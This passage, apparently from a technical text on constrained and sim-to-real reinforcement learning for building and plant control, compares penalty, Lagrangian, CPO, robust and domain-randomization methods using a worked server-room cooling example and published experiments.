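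An earlier simulation study by the same researchers, *Evaluating Reduced Order Models for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found less tolerance for another kind of error, poorly modelled thermal mass. Kerr and Howard used a detailed model of a commercial building in place of the real one and trained a controller on each of four simpler models. The fullest of the four represented the outer walls, roof, floor and internal walls separately, and the others each left out at least one of these. The controller trained on the fullest model followed the occupancy schedule, but within a wider temperature range than intended. The other three models represented thermal mass poorly, and the controllers trained on them left the building consistently too hot or too cold.

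The two results are compatible. Feedback can correct a wrong rate of heat loss, because the controller measures the drop in temperature and adds heat. A controller trained on a model with the wrong thermal mass can learn the wrong delay between its commands and their effects, and in the earlier study that error was evidently too large for feedback to correct. Kerr and Howard expect accuracy to matter more for tasks that depend on how long a building holds its heat, such as shifting energy use to cheaper hours. Pre-cooling a server room before a computing job is one such task.

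Their measure of success was also much looser than a hard limit. *Developing Building Modeling Environments for HVAC Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the laboratory's page on the wider project, gives the aim as "good enough" initial performance. The server room policy with K = 20 would pass a test of ±1 °C, since it settles 0.56 °C above its setpoint, but it still breaks the 27 °C limit. An owner could lower the setpoint to 26 °C and pay for the extra cooling. That is safe only if the error never exceeds 1 °C, which tests in one house cannot establish for another plant.

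The 30% figure does not carry over either. If the server room's coil delivered 30% less cooling than the simulator assumed, a command of 120 kW would remove only 84 kW of heat, and the room would overheat under its usual load whatever the policy did. The finding that precise models are unnecessary holds for errors that feedback can correct without using all the available power. For a hard limit, the most useful measurements to take on the plant itself are how much cooling it delivers at full power, how fast the room warms and how late the readings arrive.

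## Training a policy under constraints

Engineers can build an operating limit into training in two ways. The simpler way is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the simulated plant breaks the limit. They can also state the limit as a constraint separate from the reward and use an algorithm that handles both.

### Fixed penalties

With a fixed penalty, the reward for each five-minute step in the server room becomes

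reward = −energy − p × c

where energy is in kWh, c is 1 if the room is above 27 °C and 0 otherwise, and p is the penalty. At the usual load, holding the temperature steady takes 100 kW, or 8.33 kWh per step. If p is 8, a step above the limit costs less than a step of cooling, and the best policy leaves the cooling off all day. If p is 9, the best policy lets the room warm to 27 °C and holds it there. A small change in p therefore separates a ruined server room from a compliant one.

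The right value of p also depends on the plant. If new machines raise the load to 120 kW, holding the temperature takes 10 kWh per step, and with p = 9 the best policy is again to leave the cooling off.

A very large penalty makes it hard to learn which commands save energy, because the algorithm has to estimate from samples how each command affects the chance of a breach. If p is 10,000, an error of 0.1 percentage points in that chance shifts the estimated reward by 10 kWh, as much as a whole step at full cooling. The reward then provides little incentive to use less than full cooling.

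In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) saw a penalty fail in two ways in one experiment. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle, but penalized it for leaving a zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot collected the reward but broke the limit by a wide margin. With a weight of 5, it kept its violations low but never learned to earn any reward.

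### The Lagrangian method

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) replaces the penalty with a budget:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R is its expected total reward, J_C is its expected total cost and d is the budget. The engineers choose d in physical terms, such as the number of hot steps allowed per day. They no longer have to say how many kWh a violation is worth, which nobody in Luo and colleagues' project could easily do.

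The most common solution method combines the two quantities in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ works like the penalty p, except that the algorithm adjusts it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of constraint violation. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

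λ(next) = max(0, λ + α × (J_C − d))

The penalty weight rises while the policy exceeds the constraint limit and falls while the policy is below it. The step size α sets how fast the weight changes.

In the server room example, the budget is 2.88 hot steps a day and α = 0.01. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that training finds the best policy for each λ before the next update. Each simulated day starts at 25 °C, so with the cooling off the room reaches 27 °C after one step and stays above it for the other 287.

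| Update | λ before | Hot steps per day | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 287 | 2.84 |
| 2 | 2.84 | 287 | 5.68 |
| 3 | 5.68 | 287 | 8.52 |
| 4 | 8.52 | 0 | 8.49 |

After the third update, λ exceeds 8.33 and the policy starts to cool the room. It is now under budget, so λ falls by about 0.03 per update. After seven compliant policies, λ drops below 8.33 and the next policy turns the cooling off again. That raises λ to 11.16. It then takes 99 updates for λ to fall back below 8.33, and the cycle repeats. Averaged over the whole run, hot steps approach the budget of 2.88 a day, but about one policy in a hundred never cools the room.

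Real training is less abrupt because the policy changes gradually, but the multiplier still lags. It adds up past violations, like the integral term of a PI controller, so it starts to rise only after the policy exceeds its budget. In one of Achiam and colleagues' runs, a robot trained with a Lagrangian method stayed roughly within its budget until about the 350th iteration, when it learned to run. Violations then spiked because the multiplier rose too slowly. Starting λ at 1,000 prevented violations in simpler tasks but could greatly reduce reward.

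Researchers have borrowed remedies from control engineering because the problem resembles that of a badly tuned controller. PID Lagrangian methods add two terms to the classic update, one for the present violation and one for how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances, and derives the PID and classic updates as special cases. The method was tested only in simulation.

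Achiam and colleagues point out that the basic method guarantees the constraint only for the converged policy, so policies from earlier in training may violate it. Even for the converged policy, the guarantee covers only the expected cost, so the cost on a single day can still be very high.

Violations during training in a simulator do no damage, but the oscillation still matters because engineers must choose one policy from the run to install. If the run stops at the wrong update, the final policy is the one that never cools. Engineers should therefore test each saved policy separately, since the average over the last part of training can look fine even when the final policy is not. If training continues on the plant, every bad policy in the cycle will control the real equipment.

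### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to keep every policy near its budget during training, including the early ones. It computes a new multiplier from scratch at each update:

1. Run the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate from this data how small changes to the policy would alter both totals.
3. Choose the change with the largest estimated gain in reward, provided that the estimated cost stays within d and the new policy stays close to the old one.
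4. Check the proposal against the data, and take a smaller step if it fails.

"Close" means that the average KL divergence, a measure of how differently two policies choose their commands, is at most δ. The policies that satisfy this limit form the trust region. The limit is needed because the data came from the old policy and gives little information about a very different one. If the current policy is over budget and no policy in the trust region is within budget, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

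Achiam and colleagues proved a worst-case bound for each update:

J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε/(1 − γ)²

In this bound, ε is the largest change in expected total cost, over all states, from switching to the new policy for a single step. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is d + 1,400 × ε. With a cost of 0 or 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.07. In theory, a stricter update would satisfy the constraint exactly, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

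CPO did better in experiments than its bound suggests. In five simulated robot tasks, it brought the cost almost straight to the limit and kept it there, while the Lagrangian method often over- or undershot. Achiam and colleagues also created a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost, which removed nearly all the remaining error. Researchers still build on CPO's update, for example in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026). CPO offers approximate compliance with the expected-cost budget at each update in the training environment.

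### A heat pump with an indoor temperature bound

Zhang, Frison and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control*, compared these methods on a task much closer to plant control than teaching robots to run. They simulated an old, poorly insulated building and a newer one, both based on real buildings. Every 15 minutes, the policy set the temperature of the water leaving the heat pump. It had to use little electricity while keeping the rooms at 20 °C or above. Each policy trained for 10,000 simulated days and then ran for a simulated year. Zhang and colleagues accepted a result if the temperature deviated by less than 0.05 °C on average and never by 2.5 °C or more.

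These are the results with exact temperature readings:

| Method | Old building: kWh | Average deviation, °C | Largest, °C | New building: kWh | Average deviation, °C | Largest, °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 2 | 3,803 | 0.003 | 1.13 | 1,433 | 0.000 | 0.15 |
| Fixed penalty of 30 | 4,729 | 0.000 | 0.16 | 1,897 | 0.000 | 0.06 |
| Lagrangian | 3,452 | 0.212 | 4.64 | 852 | 0.482 | 5.70 |
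| CPO | 19,724 | 0.006 | 2.08 | 30,900 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Log barrier | 3,652 | 0.047 | 2.01 | 1,178 | 0.073 | 1.33 |
| MPC | 3,451 | 0.014 | 2.17 | 1,186 | 0.042 | 3.52 |

The Lagrangian policy saved electricity by letting the rooms get too cold. CPO kept them warm, but its energy use climbed during training, and in the new building it used 26 times as much energy as MPC. MPC forecast with the simulator's own equations but still broke the 2.5 °C criterion in that building, because its temperature limit was also a penalty, with a weight that may have needed retuning.

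Zhang and colleagues favor the log barrier method, which replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty function. Constraint cost below the budget adds no penalty. Just above the budget, the penalty grows by 0.1 per unit of constraint cost. This rate rises to 10 by the time the excess reaches one unit, then stays there. The method has no multiplier that could oscillate, and it lets the policy explore close to the limit, where the cheapest acceptable heating strategy lies.

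The reported figures support the simple penalty fairly well, though. In four tests (both buildings, with and without random errors of around half a degree in the readings), the log barrier policy met both comfort criteria twice. The fixed penalty of 2 met them every time but used 4 to 22% more electricity. Raising the penalty to 30 added another 24 to 65%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the constrained methods, because the penalty values came from tuning in earlier work and the constrained methods had a budget above zero, which allowed some deviation. Still, it suggests that any constrained method should have to beat a well-tuned penalty as a baseline.

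### Counting violations on a 2026 benchmark

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a wider comparison in which nobody retuned the penalty for each task. It trained seven safe RL methods, and one that ignored costs, on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, repeating each run with ten random seeds. All the methods in the table below build on PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard RL algorithm that keeps policy updates small. A policy counted as safe if its average cost was below 25 per episode.

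| Method | Safe tasks, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| Fixed penalty | 88% | 38% | 25% |
| Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| PID Lagrangian | 100% | 50% | 88% |

The percentages don't show how far each method missed the budget. At level 2, the PID Lagrangian policies failed on four tasks, with costs between 25.2 and 26.5. The fixed-penalty policies failed on five, with costs from 33.8 to 333. An adaptive multiplier thus got close to the requested budget in almost every case, unlike a single fixed weight. But complying with the budget lowered the Lagrangian method's rewards, which were the highest among the safe methods in only two of the 24 cases.

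Tomilin and colleagues also measured violations during training for four of the methods on the level 1 tasks. On one task, which limits a humanoid robot's speed, three of the four methods exceeded the budget during training, although all four finished within it. The PID version overshot less than the basic Lagrangian method on every task where either overshot, as its designers intended.

In such benchmarks where the cost is either 0 or 1, a policy can break its limit 24 times in every episode and still count as safe.

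### Constraints on every step

State-wise methods aim to meet the stricter condition. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a state-wise CMDP, in which the cost of every step must stay within its limit. A day in the server room then has 288 constraints instead of one, far more than an algorithm like CPO can conveniently handle.

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) gets back to one constraint by limiting the worst violation of the episode. The trick is to add the largest violation so far, M, to the state and to charge only for exceeding it:

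D = max(c − M, 0)

If the room is 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 °C above its limit at four successive steps, the charges are 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.2. They add up to 0.5, the largest violation. Because the charges form an ordinary sum, the trust-region method needs few changes to handle them. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) uses the same technique.

The resulting guarantee still applies to an average, the expected worst violation. If the owner allows 0.1 °C, a policy that overheats the room by 10 °C on one day in a hundred still passes. Allowing zero rules this out in principle, but about 60% of training batches of 50 simulated days will contain no such day, so the algorithm will have no violation to correct.

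*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) tries to close this gap by aiming for compliance at every step with high probability. The policy updates that its theory prescribes are often very small, so the practical version uses a trust region, with recovery steps for when an update goes wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't exactly cover the version that people run.

Another approach gives each state its own multiplier. A neural network could learn a high multiplier for a room at 26.9 °C with a large job coming, and a multiplier of zero at 24 °C. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such networks make the oscillation worse, partly because they also raise the multiplier in safe states that resemble dangerous ones. The paper adds a quadratic penalty to address this.

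None of these methods can guarantee that a policy will avoid constraint violations from the first step. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* states that nobody can guarantee hard state-wise safety during training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. Much the same limit applies when a policy moves to a plant with unfamiliar dynamics.

### The exact augmented Lagrangian

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, also add a quadratic penalty, but keep a single multiplier for each constraint. With φ = J_C − d, the amount by which the policy is over budget, their objective for one constraint is

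L = J_R − λ × φ − (β/2) × max(0, φ)²

The last term takes effect immediately, while λ is still adjusting. With λ = 5, β = 2 and a policy that is 3 units over the limit, the marginal penalty is 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 per unit. Once the policy is back within the limit, the marginal penalty returns to 5. A second version, PPO-EAL-m, also raises λ when the constraint cost has risen since the last update. The three parts together resemble a PID controller.

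"Exact" means that, for some finite β, the solutions of this problem match local solutions of the original constrained problem, as long as λ is near its correct value. A pure penalty may need a very large weight to produce the same match, and such a large weight makes training unstable.

The convergence proof relies on strong assumptions. The multiplier must change much more slowly than the policy, and the step sizes must shrink over time. Ding and colleagues also assume that the idealized training process can settle only at points that satisfy the constraints. This assumption rules out cycles like the one in the server room. They chose a small β instead of deriving it from the theory, and the policy violated some limits when they made β 50 or 100 times larger.

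In the hardest simulated task used to test PPO-EAL and PPO-EAL-m, a four-legged robot had limits on the position, speed and torque of its joints. Each limit had a target for the maximum share of samples that could exceed it. For the position limit, the target was 1%. Unconstrained PPO exceeded that limit in 8.3% of samples, and PPO-EAL-m in 0.84%. However, results varied with the random seed. Over five seeds, PPO-EAL clearly missed at least one target in three runs, and PPO-EAL-m in two.

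Ding and colleagues then transferred policies from simulation to a real robot arm that had to fit a gear onto a shaft. The training constraint was to keep the contact force at or below 15 N in more than 99.8% of samples. PPO-EAL completed the task in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 30% for PPO. In successful trials, the average peak force was 53.4 N with PPO, 28.7 N with PPO-EAL and 21.5 N with PPO-EAL-m.

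Constrained training clearly made the real robot gentler. Even the best average peak force was well above the 15 N limit, though, so a typical successful trial exceeded it at least briefly. The training target allowed the force to exceed the limit on rare occasions, and Ding and colleagues did not report how long it did so on the real robot, so the results do not show how much of the excess came from the simulator.

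### A constraint that holds only in the simulator

The main objection to all these methods is that they constrain the policy only in the simulator. The algorithm computes J_C from simulated temperatures, and neither the multiplier nor the trust region contains any information about the real plant. Su and colleagues warn that a policy that satisfies its constraints in theory may violate them in deployment because simulation models differ from real power systems.

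Energy-saving policies still tend to run close to a limit after constrained training, because the best policy usually uses its whole cost budget. On the benchmark's easiest obstacle course, both Lagrangian methods finished with a cost of 24.9 against a limit of 25. In the server room, the best constrained policy would hold the simulated temperature at exactly 27 °C, and the fouled coil would put the real room over the limit within one step.

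Engineers can leave a margin by training with a limit stricter than the physical one, as Ding and colleagues did when they capped the robot's joint torque at 75 Nm instead of 80. The margin needed depends on how strongly the policy responds to errors. As with the feedback rules for the fouled coil, training in a single simulator does not favor the stronger response, even with a constraint.

Constrained training is still useful because it produces a policy better suited to the safeguards that follow. If a policy has learned to leave the cooling off, a device that corrects unsafe commands has to overrule it at nearly every step and effectively becomes the controller. A constrained policy should need far fewer corrections.

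A policy trained under a strict limit on days with the 130 kW computing job can also learn to cool the room before the job begins. If the room is already too warm by then, no command that a safeguard substitutes can keep the temperature within the limit.

The gear experiment supports this reply, since on real equipment the constrained policies pressed about half as hard as the unconstrained one. But Ding and colleagues describe their constraints as soft, acknowledge that the transfer depends heavily on an accurate simulator, and plan to add a shield to provide rigorous guarantees.

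## Training against many possible plants

Engineers seldom know a plant's parameters exactly, but they can often name a plausible range. In the server room, the cooling strength b might be anywhere from 0.018 to 0.022, depending on how dirty the coil is. Training can use such a range in three main ways. Domain randomization trains one policy to perform well on average across many simulators with different parameters. Robust constrained RL requires the policy to be safe in the worst of those simulators. Back-off, a term from process engineering, lowers the limit during training so that the policy keeps a margin from the real one.

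Three simulated rooms, with b = 0.018, 0.020 and 0.022, are enough to show how differently these work.

### Good on average

Domain randomization draws a new set of physical parameters, ξ, for each training episode, from a probability distribution that the engineers choose. With a cost budget d, the problem is

maximize E[J_R(π, ξ)] subject to E[J_C(π, ξ)] ≤ d

where J_R and J_C are the expected total reward and cost of policy π in simulator ξ, and E is the average over simulators.

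The method comes from robotics. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes an early success in which a detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2018, researchers working with a four-legged robot found that randomizing the dynamics was not enough. They first had to improve their actuator model, and then randomized only what remained uncertain.

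In the server room, randomization makes training favor strong feedback. The feedback rules with K = 20 and K = 50 looked identical in a single simulator. When the fouled coil is included, the K = 20 rule breaks the limit in one room out of three, with an average of about 94 hot steps a day, while the K = 50 rule has none. A policy that also receives past readings can infer b from them. For example, if the room warmed by 0.2 °C after a 100 kW command under the usual load, the coil must be fouled.

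The method's weakness is that it constrains only the average across rooms. With a budget of 2.88 hot steps a day, a policy that keeps two of the three rooms cool may overheat the third for 8.64 steps, or about 43 minutes, every day. If the engineers give a fouled coil a probability of only 1%, the policy may overheat the room with that coil all day and still meet the budget.

Randomization can also fail when every simulator is almost right. As and colleagues construct an example with two commands, where the more rewarding one has, say, a 51% chance of leading to a costly state in every simulator but a 52% chance on the plant. The budget allows exactly 51%, so training picks that command, and the policy then exceeds the budget on the plant. This can happen however small the error is, and drawing more simulators does not help because they all share it.

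### Safe in the worst case

Robust constrained RL replaces both averages with worst cases:

maximize min J_R(π, p) subject to max J_C(π, p) ≤ d

The minimum and maximum are over all plants p in an uncertainty set. In the room, the worst plant for the 27 °C limit is always the one with b = 0.018. At 26.6 °C and the usual load, the policy must therefore command at least 88.9 kW, whereas 80 kW would be enough if b were 0.020.

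Larger problems are harder, partly because different plants can be the worst case for different limits. If the owner also set a minimum temperature to prevent condensation, the room with b = 0.022 would be the worst case for that limit. Much of the theory also allows the worst case to be chosen independently for each state and command, so b could be 0.022 at 26 °C and 0.018 at 26.5 °C. This simplifies the computation but makes past readings useless for working out b.

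The Lagrangian method has less theoretical support here. In an ordinary CMDP, under mild conditions, the best value found by penalizing the cost with an adjustable weight equals the best value of the original constrained problem, a property called strong duality. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, prove with a two-state example that strong duality can fail in the robust version. A search for the right weight may therefore miss the best safe policy, although they add that it could still succeed.

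Their own algorithm has no multiplier. It builds on CRPO, an earlier algorithm that improves the reward while the policy is within budget and reduces the cost when it is not. They tested it on a grid world and a toy car that has to climb a hill, where the original CRPO could break the limits in the worst case.

### A lower limit during training

Back-off keeps an ordinary training problem and moves the limit. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, want a whole production batch to stay within all its limits with probability at least 1 − α. If gⱼ(t) ≤ 0 expresses limit j at time t (in the room, g = T − 27), they solve

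maximize E[J_R(π)] subject to gⱼ(t) + mⱼ(t) ≤ 0 for every j and t

where mⱼ(t) is the back-off. A penalty in the reward enforces the lowered limits. Too small a back-off permits violations, while too large a one wastes production or leaves no policy that meets the limits. They look for the smallest sufficient values:

1. Train a policy with no back-off and simulate many batches with random parameters.
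2. For each limit and time, set a first back-off equal to the distance between the average batch and a nearly worst one.
3. Scale these values, retrain, simulate again, and repeat until just enough batches stay within the original limits.

The share of good batches is only an estimate, so the method uses the lower end of its confidence interval. With 1,000 simulated batches, a 99% target and 99% confidence, at most two batches may fail.

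Petsagkourakis and colleagues applied this to a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria produce a natural colorant. The policy set the light and the nitrate inflow, and several growth parameters varied by around 10%. Almost half the batches broke a limit without back-off. Adding it kept every batch within the limits and lowered the final product concentration by only about 2%, from 0.167 to 0.163.

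The 99% holds for the simulated distribution of batches. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) used back-offs with a model fitted to data and reported a small but clear mismatch when the policy was moved from the model to the process.

The back-off the server room needs depends on the policy. With the fouled coil, the K = 50 rule needs 0.22 °C and the K = 20 rule needs 0.56 °C. The 130 kW computing job needs 0.72 °C, because the room must be at 25.68 °C instead of 26.4 °C when the job starts. Time-varying back-offs, like those of Petsagkourakis and colleagues, can be larger around the job than on a quiet afternoon.

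A lower limit does not correct a wrong estimate of how long cooling takes. Suppose the engineers train with b = 0.020 alone and a limit of 26.28 °C. The policy learns to cool the room to 25.68 °C before the job, which is cool enough even for a fouled coil. But full power in that simulator cools the room by 0.4 °C per step, so from 26.28 °C the policy learns to start cooling only ten minutes before the job. With the fouled coil, the room cools only to 25.96 °C in that time and reaches 27.28 °C by the end of the job. Training on simulators with different values of b can teach the policy to start earlier.

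### SPiDR: a charge for disagreement

Robust methods usually require engineers to rebuild their training software. With SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization), As and colleagues aim to keep the simplicity of domain randomization and add a safety guarantee. SPiDR starts from their bound on the real cost. The bound is the simulated cost plus an allowance for the distance between simulated and real next states. With many simulators, both terms become averages over ξ.

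If the algorithm adds the allowance to the cost during training, a policy that meets the budget in simulation will also meet it on the plant. The new cost of a step is

c̃ = c + γ × L/(1 − γ) × D

where D is the largest distance between the real next state and any simulator's prediction of it. As before, L is how sharply the expected future cost changes with the state. Neither D nor L is known without data from the plant. SPiDR therefore replaces the whole second term with λ × v, where v is the variance of the simulators' predictions and λ is a weight that the engineers choose. (This λ stays fixed, unlike the Lagrange multiplier.) The algorithm works as follows:

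1. Draw parameters for a set of simulators, and for each of them draw a further group of n simulators.
2. Run the policy in each main simulator. At every step, give the same state and command to all n simulators in its group.
3. Compute the variance of their predicted next states, summed over the state variables. This is v.
4. Record c + λ × v as the cost of the step, and continue from the main simulator's own next state.
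5. Train the policy on these records with any CMDP algorithm.

The safety theorem follows almost directly from the bound. If the penalty is at least as large as the allowance at every step, the real cost is at most the penalized cost, which training keeps within d. The theorem also assumes that some policy can meet the penalized budget and that L is finite.

Everything then depends on whether λ × v really exceeds the mismatch. As and colleagues support this with a second theorem, which says that with high probability

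D ≤ C₁ × v + C₂ × ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where ε limits how far the real plant may be from the mixture of simulators, and C₁ to C₄ are constants or nearly so. Only the first term appears in the algorithm's penalty. The ε term does not shrink however many simulators the engineers add, and they cannot measure ε without plant data. The second theorem also requires the simulators' predictions to differ by some minimum amount in every situation. If all the simulators make the same mistake, v can be close to zero when D is large.

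Tangri and Calliess add that SPiDR's guarantee belongs to the training procedure and does not certify an individual policy on the actual plant.

### Why the penalty can discourage cooling

In the server room, the simulators agree about the heat and disagree only about the cooling, so their disagreement grows with the command. From 26.6 °C under the usual load, they predict the following:

| Command | Coolest prediction | Hottest prediction | Variance v |
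|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kW | 28.6 °C | 28.6 °C | 0 |
| 50 kW | 27.5 °C | 27.7 °C | 0.01 |
| 100 kW | 26.4 °C | 26.8 °C | 0.04 |
| 120 kW | 25.96 °C | 26.44 °C | 0.058 |

At 100 kW, for example, the three predictions are 26.4, 26.6 and 26.8 °C. Their squared deviations from the mean sum to 0.08, and dividing by 2 gives the sample variance of 0.04.

SPiDR thus penalizes a 100 kW cooling command four times as heavily as a 50 kW command, although the room overheats in all three simulators at 50 kW and in none at 100 kW. Switching the cooling off incurs no penalty, because all three simulators then give the same prediction, that the room will overheat. The penalty is largest for strong cooling, which keeps the room within its temperature limit.

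A hot room still incurs the ordinary cost, so the outcome depends on λ. As and colleagues suggest starting with a penalty about as large as the cost itself, which here means λ = 25. Without discounting, a day at 100 kW then has a penalized cost of 288, compared with 287 for a day with no cooling. Both are far over the budget of 2.88, so the penalized problem has no solution and the theorem does not apply.

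A policy that holds the temperature can fit the budget only if λ is at most about 0.25. At that value, the penalty for normal cooling uses nearly the whole budget, and the policy must avoid hot steps in all three rooms. This would protect the room, but only in the way a smaller budget would.

The theorem's main assumption also fails in this room. If the real b is 0.018, the largest distance D is 0.4 °C at 100 kW and 0.2 °C at 50 kW. Halving the command halves D but divides the variance v by four, so the ratio of D to v doubles. That ratio is 100 at 10 kW and keeps growing as the command approaches zero, so no fixed λ is large enough for every command.

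Planning for b = 0.018 avoids these problems because it evaluates each command by the hottest prediction. It favors strong cooling near the limit and starts cooling early enough for the computing job. From 26.5 °C, the policy starts cooling at full power half an hour before the job and has the room below 25.68 °C when the job begins. If the coil is clean, a policy that pre-cools to 25.68 °C ends the job at 26.28 °C, having removed about 3 kWh more heat than necessary. Part of this extra cooling is not wasted, since a cooler room needs less cooling afterwards.

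This works because the dangerous value of b is obvious. In a plant with dozens of interacting parameters, the worst combination may differ for each limit and state, so a measure that doesn't require knowing it becomes more attractive.

### SPiDR on robots

Yarden As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. They trained every policy only in simulation, with five random seeds, then ran it five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. For the car, the cost counted collisions, weighted by their energy, and departures from the permitted area. For the Go1, it counted time steps on which any joint came too close to the end of its range.

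SPiDR stayed within the budget on both machines. Plain domain randomization exceeded it by a wide margin, although its policies had complied in simulation. SPiDR also did better at the car's task because it drove more slowly and didn't overshoot the target. On the Go1, it completed every trial without falling. RAMU, a robust method that trains in a single simulator, followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, but As and colleagues acknowledge that it might have done better with randomized simulators.

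They also tried two simpler remedies on the car task. Training with a cost budget of zero reduced the real car's violations but did not bring them within the limit, because the training algorithm could not find a policy with zero cost. In simulation, the policy still broke the limit after they widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The test simulator included tire forces that the training simulators lacked, and probably no throttle value can reproduce the effect of those forces.

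SPiDR met the budget on all six simulated benchmark tasks, while plain randomization and training in one simulator failed to meet it on any. The tests were fairly demanding because, in five of the tasks, parameters such as a robot's mass, length or friction varied in the test but stayed fixed in training. On the three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number of simulators, groups of eight or more were enough, and groups of up to 32 added little computing time.

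The results are good evidence that disagreement is a useful warning for robots. The effects of strong commands are less predictable both for robots and in the server room. Strong commands are usually also the dangerous ones for a fast car, but in a cooling plant, doing nothing breaks the limit. The tests by As and colleagues covered only robots and simulated mechanical systems, so they do not settle how well the penalty works for cooling.

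Their way of choosing λ is also poorly suited to a hard limit. They start with a high value and lower it in trials on the real system until the measured cost is close to the budget. An operator who must keep the temperature at or below 27 °C would have to stop at the first value that does so.

### A plasma jet and a heat pump

In *Sim-to-real transfer reinforcement learning for control of thermal effects*, Witman, Gidon and colleagues used domain randomization to train policies that controlled heating by a real helium plasma jet, a device for treating surfaces and wounds. The policy read the surface temperature every 1.3 seconds and chose a power between 1.1 and 5.0 W, which a lower-level PI loop then held. Different materials heat up at very different rates under the jet.

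One policy learned on a simple heat-balance model with the parameters of glass. Another learned on twelve parameter pairs chosen to represent a range of materials, with random noise added to the temperature. Witman and colleagues then ran both on three real surfaces while the target temperature changed. These are the average errors in °C:

| Surface | Glass-only policy, simulated | Glass-only policy, real | Randomized policy, simulated | Randomized policy, real |
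|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Aluminum | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Polyimide | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The randomized policy outperformed the glass-only policy on every surface, including glass. It also changed the power far less, with a total change on polyimide about a quarter as large. In simulation the two policies performed almost equally well on aluminum, but on the real jet the glass-only policy's error was more than twice that of the randomized one. Training on the jet itself would have taken about 75 days of continuous operation, compared with under two hours in simulation.

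The experiment shows that a policy trained with randomization can transfer to physical equipment without retraining, but it did not test a hard limit. The only limits were on power, and the software enforced them by cutting off excessive commands. Witman and colleagues measured average error and left out the first 60 steps of each run, so a brief overshoot would hardly show in their results.

*Safe and Efficient Control of a Brayton Cycle Heat Pump*, by Tran and Yücel, studies an industrial heat pump, which is closer to the kind of plant where limits matter. Tran and Yücel used a model of a German prototype that has air as its working fluid. They calibrated the model against measurements from the prototype, and its errors in temperature, pressure and flow were below 2%. They ran the policies only on this model, not on the prototype itself.

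Tran and Yücel matched the width of each parameter's random range to their uncertainty about it. They varied well-measured compressor characteristics by 2% in either direction, and heat transfer and actuator delays by up to 40%. The main safety concern was thermal stress in a heat exchanger, so they limited how fast the exchanger could store heat. A policy that controlled everything exceeded this limit slightly. A combined design, in which PI loops controlled the temperature and the policy controlled the rest, stayed within the limit and used less energy.

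Both designs kept working on 50 further variations of the model. These came from the same ranges as the training variations, so they tested whether the policies had learned to handle those ranges, but not whether the real machine lies within them. The limit was also soft, enforced by a penalty that was low for small, brief violations.

### Outside the range

All of these methods prepare a policy for the plants the engineers thought of. Suppose the coil becomes so dirty that b falls to 0.017. A policy that planned for 0.018 starts the computing job at 25.68 °C, and the room reaches 27.36 °C.

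The randomized policy reached a similar limit on the plasma jet. It kept the temperature within about 0.5 °C of its target as Witman and colleagues moved the jet away from the surface in 2 mm steps. At around 10 mm, however, the discharge began to detach from the surface, and the temperature and power fluctuated because the available power could no longer control the heating.

A policy can also leave the range in which the model is reliable. Tran and Yücel's most efficient policy saved energy by lowering the pressure at the compressor inlet during steady operation. The machine had run at pressures down to 0.8 bar, but training allowed pressures down to 0.55 bar because the measurements suggested the optimum might be below 0.8. Randomizing the model's parameters offers little protection if its equations are wrong at those pressures.

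If the engineers widen the range to include b = 0.016, full cooling removes only 1.92 °C per step from a room that gains 2 °C, so no policy is safe in the worst case. They then need a bigger cooling system or a rule for shutting down servers. Even when a safe policy exists, the extra caution from a wider range usually lowers reward. Han and Feng (2026) argue in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* that worst-case methods, including SPiDR, are more reliable when the mismatch is large but tend to produce overly conservative policies that perform worse.

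Han and Feng's remedy is to start cautiously, use the first real readings to estimate which plant the policy is controlling, and reduce the caution as the estimate improves. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also starts with a cautious policy, which it trains with SPiDR and uses as the starting point for later learning.

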